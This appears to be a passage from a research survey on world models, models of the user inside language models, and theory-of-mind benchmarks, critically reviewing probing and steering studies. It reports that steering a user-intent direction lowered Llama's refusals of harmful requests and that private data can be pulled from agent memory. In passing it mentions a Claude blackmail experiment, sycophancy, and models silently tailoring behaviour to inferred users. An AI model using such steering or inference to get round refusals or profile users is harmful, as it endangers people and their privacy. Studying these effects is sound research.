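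The researchers then checked whether these answers were consistent with any single map. Two journeys that have reached the same intersection and are heading for the same destination should have the same possible continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes contained many streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

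Networks trained on random wandering coped with detours much better than networks trained on efficient routes, presumably because the random journeys included streets that efficient routes avoid. What a network learns about its environment therefore depends on how varied its training data is, and good performance on ordinary journeys gives little indication of how it would handle a blocked street. This result does not conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which implies an accurate causal model only for agents that keep performing well after such changes to the environment.

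### Orbits without Newton

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has discovered Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the network learned Newton's laws, because Kepler predicted orbits accurately by working out that they are ellipses, without knowing about gravity.

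The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. A network that had already learned to think of orbits in Newton's terms should have filled in the rest easily. The transformer did it badly, although a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities did well.

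Vafa and colleagues also used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the transformer's predictions across many solar systems. It produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of the planet's mass. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because all five samples came from one network's predictions, and the program can produce a different formula each time if the predictions are poor. The test does show that the network failed to recover Newton's law.

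The network still failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, even when given two correct answers from each orbit. This version addressed the possibility that the network had no way to learn a planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit around a much heavier sun.

To measure such failures more generally, they developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples. For Othello, they labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on 100 examples and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different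 boards apart. A transformer with no prior Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The trained network had particular trouble distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves, understandably, since its original training only rewarded predicting legal moves. But it had learned something about the board as a whole. When both transformers were trained to identify which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%.

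These results are compatible with the steering experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to choose legal moves. The inductive bias probe shows that such a network does not automatically rely on that representation when it learns a new task from a few examples. Random labels are a harsh test, though, because in practice a new task usually has some connection to what the network already knows. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a mapping from inputs to states, so their probe does not test whether a network can predict the effects of actions either.

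There is little evidence about larger models. The researchers could not run the full probe on commercial language models, so they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt called these numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. The masses don't change within a solar system, so anyone who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could have worked out all the rest from a single one. These models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied. Developers have since released much more capable models, and a test of five solar systems is weak evidence of how those would do.

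### Errors that grow over a rollout

An imperfect world model becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose that every step adds an error of at most ε and that the model multiplies any existing error by at most L. After k steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the limit is 0.07 after 5 steps and 0.72 after 15. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05. How much the limit grows therefore depends on whether the model magnifies or dampens errors. This is one reason Dreamer simulates only short sequences and planning robots take a new observation after each action.

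Parmar argues that an attacker could alter a single observation and let the error spread through the model's later predictions. His experiments provide little support for this. The main one used an untrained network with 64 hidden units and random weights. Over 200 trials, he compared the error from one altered observation with the error in a network without memory. The ratio was 2.26 after one step, 1.01 after two and 0.02 after five. By Parmar's definition, an attack persists only if the ratio is still well above 1 at later steps, which it wasn't. In a variant with some randomness, the ratio was 0.65 from the start.

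He also tested a real DreamerV3 model, but used a debugging version with artificial observations. Its ratio was 0.03 after one step. The survey's better evidence comes from work it cites, including an attack on driving world models that raised planning errors by about 20%.

### Policies that exploit flaws in the model

A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward will also find plans whose reward the model overestimates. If 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 2.5. Searching through more plans makes the overestimate larger, so a more powerful planner can make the problem worse.

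In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments with a shooting game, where the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, the controller found a way of moving that, in some attempts, stopped the monsters in the learned model from shooting at all. They made such tricks harder to exploit by adding randomness to the model's predictions, and tested how much it needed. With very little randomness, the model's monsters failed to shoot whatever the controller did, so it got no practice at dodging. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in that model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. With considerably more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

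A policy trained on simulated people could go wrong in the same way. If the simulated customers accept any offer that mentions a deadline, a sales agent will learn to mention deadlines constantly, regardless of how real customers respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that every system trained inside a flawed simulator inherits the flaw "silently, at scale", and that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

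Parmar describes two training methods that offer some protection against this. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, and MOReL penalises the system for entering situations that the training data does not cover. Both make a system more cautious in unfamiliar situations, but they rely on the model's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors, so they don't help where the model is confident but wrong.

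## Models of the user found inside language models

Researchers can use probes and steering, as they did on Othello-GPT, to find out what a chatbot has inferred about its user. This is harder than with Othello because a conversation does not determine the user's age or mood the way a list of moves determines the board.

### Reading the user's age and class

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta. To get conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. On these conversations, linear probes identified gender with 94% accuracy, education with 96%, socioeconomic status with 97% and age, in four bands, with 98%.

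These probes read activations after an added question about the user, which might have led the model to infer something it otherwise would not have. A second set, the control probes, read activations at the end of the user's message and scored between 91% and 96%. Chen and colleagues used the control probes to steer the activations towards a different kind of user, and the model's answers changed. For example, its answer to a question about flights to Hawaii depended on the social class they had assigned to the user.

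They also built a dashboard that shows the probes' readings next to the chat and lets users change them. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that mentioning a transistor radio might move the age reading to "older adult", and even "Hi, how are you?" might move it from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult". Unlike the radio, a greeting reveals almost nothing about age. But a probe has to divide its probability among the four age bands whatever the activations contain, so a shift after a greeting may have little to do with what the model has inferred.

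Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control.

### What the wording gives away

A reanalysis in October 2026 cast doubt on what the probes' accuracies mean. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. The classifier used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters, without Llama's activations or any other language model, and did about as well as the probes.

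| | Most common answer | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording only | Wording only, other author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

The first column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. All four reading probes fall within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and all four control probes score slightly below it. The classifier did just as well (91% to 98%) when Garg removed the chatbot's replies and kept only the user's turns. The clues were therefore in what the simulated users wrote. A language model playing a pensioner, for example, will tend to write like one in every message.

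When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% (last column). So some of the clues the classifier had learned were about how GPT-3.5 in particular writes such characters, rather than about the users.

The probes' high accuracies therefore do not establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. They also fail the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a learned model, because an equally simple classifier given only the text does about as well. Viégas and Wattenberg also co-wrote the dashboard paper.

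But Garg's result doesn't rule out a user model either, as he points out. If wording alone gives 98% accuracy, a network with an excellent model of the user's age could do at most two percentage points better. These conversations are therefore too easy to show whether a network has such a model or only carries the user's words forward.

### What data would decide the question

Garg concludes that a proper test needs conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. They should still contain clues about the user, but ones that require knowledge or reasoning that a word counter cannot learn from its training examples. For example, a user who mentions in 2026 that she started school the year the Berlin Wall fell is probably in her early forties. Llama could infer this from historical facts learned in training, but a word counter could do so only if other users of that age had also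 mentioned the Wall in its training examples.

Probes have passed tests of this kind on other subjects. Garg also re-examined a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons did no better than chance. Othello-GPT also passes, since linear probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's identified 99% of squares correctly, compared with 81% for a classifier based on who had placed each disc, without accounting for flips. Llama 2's map of New York City does not pass, because the spelling of the place names predicts their locations about as well as the largest model's activations do.

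Researchers could run a first test on users with existing data, by training probes on the GPT-3.5 conversations and testing them on the Llama-2-Chat ones. Wording alone predicts gender correctly only 76% of the time in that test, so a probe that stayed above 90% would be good evidence that the network represents more than the wording. Garg did not run this test. A stronger test would use real people who report their own age and education, since real users don't deliberately display either.

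### Whether the steering results survive

Garg did not examine the steering experiments, and his result does not explain them. The fact that a word counter can predict a user's class does not explain why steering changed Llama's travel advice, so the steering results are still evidence that the directions found by the control probes affect the answers.

It is less clear what those directions represent. Simulated children presumably write shorter and simpler sentences than simulated adults, so pushing the activations towards "child" might show only that the network represents simple writing and tends to answer in the same style. The Hawaii example is harder to explain by style, although a simulated rich user may also mention expensive things. Researchers could steer with a direction taken from conversations that match in style and topic but differ in who is asking, and check whether the advice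 still changes.

A direction's accuracy as a probe is also a poor guide to how strongly it steers the model. Suppose one number in the activations rises with both the user's age and the length of the message, while another rises only with length. If old and young users write equally long messages on average, the best age probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the effect of length. But steering along that direction also lowers the second number, which changes how the network represents length. Steering along the difference between the average activations for old and young users would be cleaner, because it changes only the first number.

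*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this split in three language models for truthfulness and sentiment. At a fixed level of side effects on unrelated text, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found the same split in Llama-3.1-8B for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

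Steering experiments therefore need their own controls. A researcher has to show that a push of the same size in a random direction, or towards an unrelated attribute, does not have the same effect.

### A user vector of 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) used a method that includes such controls. They studied how a model represents its user, whether or not the representation is accurate. They gave three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B) about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. For each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Five were social and demographic (gender, continent, education, political orientation and income), and the other eight included the user's intent, trust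 in AI, style of interaction and emotional state.

They then ran two copies of the same model. The first read the conversation, and a small trained component compressed its activations from about 4,000 numbers to 128. The second received only a question about the user, and another trained component added the 128 numbers to its activations. Training adjusted the two components until the second copy gave the same answers as a model that had read the conversation. Any information the second copy had about the user must therefore have come through the 128 numbers.

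Holmov and colleagues read the vector by training probes to predict the model's own answers. They also used it to steer the model from one answer towards another, such as from "male" to "female", and counted how often the answer flipped.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, user vector | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Probe accuracy, full activations | 80% | 79% | 80% |
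| Probe accuracy, random vector | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| Answers flipped, user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Answers flipped, full activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Answers flipped, random vector | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The user vector keeps nearly all the information that linear probes can read from the full activations, and it steers much better than a random push. It also steers better than the full activations, but this is less impressive because the researchers had trained it to change answers to questions of exactly this kind. The steering is also imprecise, since in Llama a push that flipped the intended answer 78% of the time flipped answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

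Nobody has compared the probes with a word counter, which is also a gap in the reading results of Chen and colleagues. The labels are somewhat unstable too. When the researchers reworded a question or reordered its options, roughly a quarter of the answers differed from the model's most common one.

Probes trained on artificial conversations may be unreliable on natural ones. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that began with a statement such as "I don't have much money." On a scale where chance is about 0.34 and 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or more on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in labels, because for natural conversations the researchers treated whatever the model said about the user as the correct answer. Still, a dashboard that works on role-played users could be badly wrong about real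 ones.

### When the model's view of the user affects refusals

The most important result for safety is that changing a model's representation of the user's intent can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after Holmov and colleagues shifted the user vector from "adversarial" to "benign" intent. Random shifts of the same size lowered the rate to 87%, as did a shift from "female" to "male". About 11 of the 36 percentage points therefore came from disturbing the network at all, and the other 25 were specific to the intent direction.

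Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model's view of the user's intent helps determine whether it refuses. That seems plausible, but the direction may represent something broader. It nearly matched the directions for a trusting user, a friendly style and a tolerance for errors. More than half of the conversations used to find it were attempts to get round safety training, so it may partly encode whether a request is harmful. In that case, pushing the activations along it could have made the model treat the request as harmless without changing its view of the user. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep a request fixed, vary what the conversation reveals about the person asking, and see whether the activations move along this direction.

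A chatbot's replies may not reveal its model of the user. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it. Inspecting a model's activations can expose inferences that are missing from its replies.

### Keeping a character's belief apart from the facts

Age and intent are fairly simple attributes, but to correct or exploit someone's mistake, a system has to represent what that person believes separately from what is true. Researchers have mostly studied this with characters in short stories.

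*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reviews earlier work on how language models represent characters' beliefs. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to read these beliefs from a network's activations, and changed the beliefs by steering. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that information about the true state of affairs appears in the earliest layers and information about a character's belief in the middle ones. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that when a question asks what a character thinks, a model infers a belief the story does not state by retrieving earlier information about what the character could see.

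Steele and colleagues studied where in the network language models represent what a character believes separately from what is true. They used texts in which, for example, Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. They copied small parts of a model's activations on one text into its processing of another to see which parts changed its answer. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

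One part of the model's activations, called the value slot, holds the cup's colour. Replacing it with the slot from a text about a green cup makes the model answer "green". But a slot identified using questions about Anna's belief changed answers about the real cup 87% to 95% as strongly, so it does not mark whether the colour is believed or real.

The second mechanism, which Steele and colleagues call a router, operates at the end of the question and selects which colour to report. To test it, they copied the router's activations from a text about a different object in a third colour. The model switched between Anna's colour and the real colour every time and never named the third, as it would have if the activations had carried a colour. The models also rely on the router in normal use. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 96%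 to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows how a probe can mislead. The steering experiments located the separation between belief and reality at the end of the question. But in one Qwen model, a linear probe on the word for the colour classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to a belief or to reality. A researcher with only that result might have concluded that the network separates the two at that word.

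This evidence all comes from very simple sentences, and the smallest models tested, with 3 billion parameters, could not do the task reliably. The characters are also people in a story, whereas a user takes part in the conversation and rarely states her beliefs. Steele and colleagues conclude that the network looks back at the text to retrieve a belief when a question requires it. If models handle users in the same way, someone who inspects a chatbot's activations before the subject comes up might find no trace of a belief that the chatbot could attribute to the user a moment later.

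### Whose emotion?

When a chatbot replies calmly to a furious customer, the exchange contains two emotions, the customer's anger and the calm of the reply. A probe that detects anger in the activations does not show whose emotion the network is representing.

Early evidence could not separate a network's model of another person's feelings from its model of the feelings of the character whose text it writes. In a product review, the reviewer is both the person whose feelings the network infers and the one whose text it continues, so the neuron that Radford and colleagues found could serve both purposes. The blackmail experiment with Claude concerned only the emotion of the model's own character.

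There is much less evidence about the user's emotion. The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied include the user's perceived emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited). OLMo-3-7B rated the user as neutral in 82% of conversations, so a probe could usually match its rating by always predicting "neutral", without detecting any emotion. The labels are also the model's own ratings, since nobody asked the users how they felt.

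Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best recognised positive reviews was different from the one that best steered the model's output. They found the same split for truthfulness, and how the activations vary is enough to explain it. The sentiment result is therefore not evidence that the network represents other people's emotions separately from those it expresses.

A better test would use conversations in which the user and the chatbot express different emotions, with a separate set of probes for each speaker. Steering the representation of the user's anger should then change how the chatbot treats the user, for example by making it apologise, without making the chatbot sound angry. Asking the chatbot whether the user is angry would not be enough, because Bajwa and Poesio found that steering what a model perceives and steering what it does can give opposite results.

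### From activations to people

The best of these experiments establish that a network contains information about a person and that changing this information changes the output. None of them measured whether a user model changes what happens to people. Holmov and colleagues counted refusals, Steele and colleagues counted colours, and the 19 people who tried the dashboard were evaluating the tool itself.

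Steering could in principle fill this gap if researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot with its user model either intact or suppressed. This would be more informative than withholding a written profile, because a chatbot without a profile can still infer a good deal from the messages. But the experiment needs a way to suppress the user model without damaging anything else, and a method that flips more than a third of the answers about other attributes is not precise enough.

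## Tests of how well AI infers people's beliefs, traits and choices

In most tests of how well AI systems understand people, the system reads something about a person and makes a prediction, and researchers count how often it is right without examining what happens inside the network. A high score has several possible explanations. The system may have memorised the test questions in training, or the wording may give the answers away. The system may have learned correlations that let it make useful predictions without representing why people act as they do. Or it may have a causal model of a mind, which it uses to work out what someone believes and wants and then predict what they will do. Only a causal model amounts to theory of mind, and it is the most likely to keep working in unfamiliar situations.

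### The false-belief task

Bob watches Alice put a ball in a box. He leaves the room, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The task is to predict where Bob will look for the ball when he comes back. The correct answer is the box, because he didn't see Alice move it. Anyone who confuses Bob's belief with the facts will say the basket. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of task in 1983 to study how children come to understand other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, write that children develop this understanding between the ages of four and six.

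One such story proves little, because a system that always names the first place mentioned would also answer "box". A good test therefore includes stories in which Bob watches the move, and stories that mention the two places in a different order.

Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 new false-belief tasks, which they could not have memorised. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the tasks. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that Kosinski found the older GPT-3.5 solved 93%, like a nine-year-old. An older model is unlikely to do that much better than its successor, so the two results probably come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules.

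In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony. But many of the tasks came from published studies that GPT-4 had probably seen in training. When Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed to recognise that she would now expect popcorn, as if it had learned the usual answer to this type of story.

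In a 2025 reply that Keller and Eisenmann describe, Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappear if the story says explicitly that the character can see into the bag. Part of the failure therefore came from the model's knowledge of the environment rather than its handling of beliefs. This only partly defends the model, because people rarely state such things in conversation.

### Forty-one open models

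Much of this debate rested on a few commercial models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying whether the character saw the object move, which place was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word.

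Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best model scored 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The 613 people who took the same test scored 82.7%. Models scored about eight points higher on average for each tenfold increase in parameters, although the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat some more than twice its size. Trott and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so their result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

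Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence said he "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks" for it there. This makes sense, because people often say "he thinks" when they believe he is wrong. This wording influenced people about as much as it influenced the average model, but what John had seen influenced people more than it influenced any of the models. Text statistics may therefore explain how people respond to the word "thinks", but they don't fully explain how people track what others know.

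### Giving the bookkeeping to a program

Leading models now often pass tests that use short false-belief stories, so newer benchmarks use longer stories with more characters. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) investigated what makes these benchmarks difficult. A language model translated each story into a list of simple events, such as Mary walking to the kitchen. An ordinary program with fixed rules then worked out the situation after each event, ignoring impossible events. Finally, the language model used the program's record to answer the question.

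The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two benchmarks. MMToM-QA has questions about the beliefs and goals of one person in a household, and MuMa-ToM has several people acting and talking.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With a list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With the program's record of each situation | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

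Claude Sonnet 4.5 started higher and gained less, rising from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA and from 58.6% to 88.6% on MuMa-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they misread events and lose track of the situation, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

This conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The program records where things are, but it also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. In the story about the ball, a record that Bob never saw it in the basket provides most of the answer, so we could equally say that the program did much of the belief reasoning.

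*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) found that models have trouble listing everything each character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly claim that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. A question about where Bob will look would miss that error. The best model scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. The main difficulty was working out which facts each character knew. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key for the 895 stories, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The researchers had first checked its work on 21 other stories against human annotations.

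Some mistakes remain even when the program's record is correct. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

### Playing against an opponent

In these stories, the system only observes the characters. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models play two games that reward anticipating an opponent. In the first, an employee decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee against an algorithm that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did.

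GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, but improved greatly when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 then matched people. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. This seems doubtful for two of the three models, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. With the instruction, DeepSeek chose to work in about 40% of rounds, up from about 1%. Just becoming less predictable to an opponent that adapts could explain much of the gain.

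The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level, and it did better against more sophisticated opponents while people did slightly worse. But the comparison was uneven, because people had three seconds for each move and believed they were playing another person, while GPT-5 had a written history of the game and could reason before answering. GPT-5 could clearly work out how to beat opponents that followed fixed rules, but it might not anticipate people equally well.

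### Personal traits from ordinary writing

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues were the first to show on a large scale that language models can infer personal details from ordinary writing. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

Researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit users and asked language models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as using human readers. Standard anonymisation software gave little protection, because it removes names and places but can leave clues such as a mention of a "hook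 turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

These figures measure how often GPT-4's answers matched those of human readers who studied the same comments and could search the web, counting only attributes those readers could infer. They do not mean that GPT-4 could identify 85% of anyone's attributes, since a writer who reveals nothing about her income, for example, does not lower the score.

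Later work treats this kind of inference as an attack. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes a defence against an attacker who inserts someone's text into a prompt and tries to get as many attributes right as possible. This objective counts every correct guess equally, so guessing someone's sex, which would be right half the time by chance, counts as much as guessing their home town. To measure how much a model infers from the text, researchers need to subtract what the model could guess without the text.

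Besides public posts, an AI agent's memory can reveal private information. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who recovered such information just by sending the agent queries.

A recent test of trait inference has better ground truth because it compares the model's answers with people's own. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Their latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which reads a person's interview and answers questionnaires as if it were that person. The participants had also completed the questionnaires themselves.

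Claude used an interview to predict participants' scores on five personality traits, each measured from 1 to 5. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.65 from predicting the sample average for everyone. The participants' own answers differed by 0.30 when they repeated the test two weeks later, so using the interview closed less than a quarter of the gap between 0.65 and 0.30.

Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual traits, but much of it may come from patterns most people share, such as scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Claude reached 0.73 from demographic details alone, even though its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the average for everyone.

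The interviews helped mainly through the facts they contained. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the facts but removed the person's style of speaking, the correlation hardly changed (0.82). In the dashboard experiment on Llama-2-Chat, by contrast, wording alone could explain the probes' accuracy. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered the correlation only to 0.80, which suggests that much shorter conversations may reveal nearly as much.

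### How often people repeat their own answers

The main test by Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Claude had to predict a person's answers without seeing them, though in some conditions it saw that person's answers to other survey questions.

When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so a simulation can't fairly be expected to match every answer. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. The last column shows how much of the gap between these two figures each method closes.

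| Method | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Claude with interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Decision trees with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned open model with interview and other survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
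| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while predictions based on an interview were a good deal more accurate. How impressive this looks depends heavily on the baseline. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted 85% accuracy from an earlier version of the study was accuracy divided by participants' own consistency, not the share of all answers predicted correctly. In the newer figures, the most common answer is correct 59.3% of the time and participants' consistency is 79.5%, so giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on that measure without using any information about individuals.

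A system can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them when retested. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random each time, saying "yes" 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a system that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time. A simulation that beat the retest figure would therefore not necessarily predict people's answers better than they could themselves.

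These scores show that the interviews make Claude a useful predictor, but achieving them doesn't require a causal model of a mind. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For instance, Claude can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The decision trees did as well as Claude without any interviews, by using correlations between survey answers that they learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

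An outside critique by Peng and colleagues found that simulated individuals resemble generic people more than the individuals they are meant to represent. Park and colleagues confirmed this for simulations based on demographics, which agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with the simulation given no personal information 64% of the time. The richer information made the simulations more individual, but they still varied less than real people do.

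### When money is at stake

Interviews did not help Claude predict what people would do with real money. Participants played five economic games where they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21.

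The simulated people were also too rational: their choices were closer than real people's to the ones that earn the most money. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, point out that engineers treat bias as an error to correct, while cognitive scientists treat it as evidence of how the mind works. A system that has to predict people needs to reproduce their biases, so better reasoning alone may not help it predict them better.

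Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, therefore trained a model on behaviour instead of interviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, then tested it on participants it had not seen. On average, the model gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's error measure.

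Centaur also predicted people's choices in some modified versions of the experiments. The training data included an experiment in which participants travelled by spaceship. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships, Centaur still predicted choices better than a specialised model. Its success on logical reasoning, a subject missing from its training data, is less convincing. The average probability it gave to people's answers rose from about 15% to 19%. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five options, so random guessing would give about 20%.

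Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", and notes that the later version in *Nature* made a weaker claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms of human thought. The critics seem right that good predictions cannot establish how people think, since many mechanisms could produce the same choices. But a company that wants to predict its customers' choices may not care whether the model thinks as they do.

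### Predicting the effect of an action

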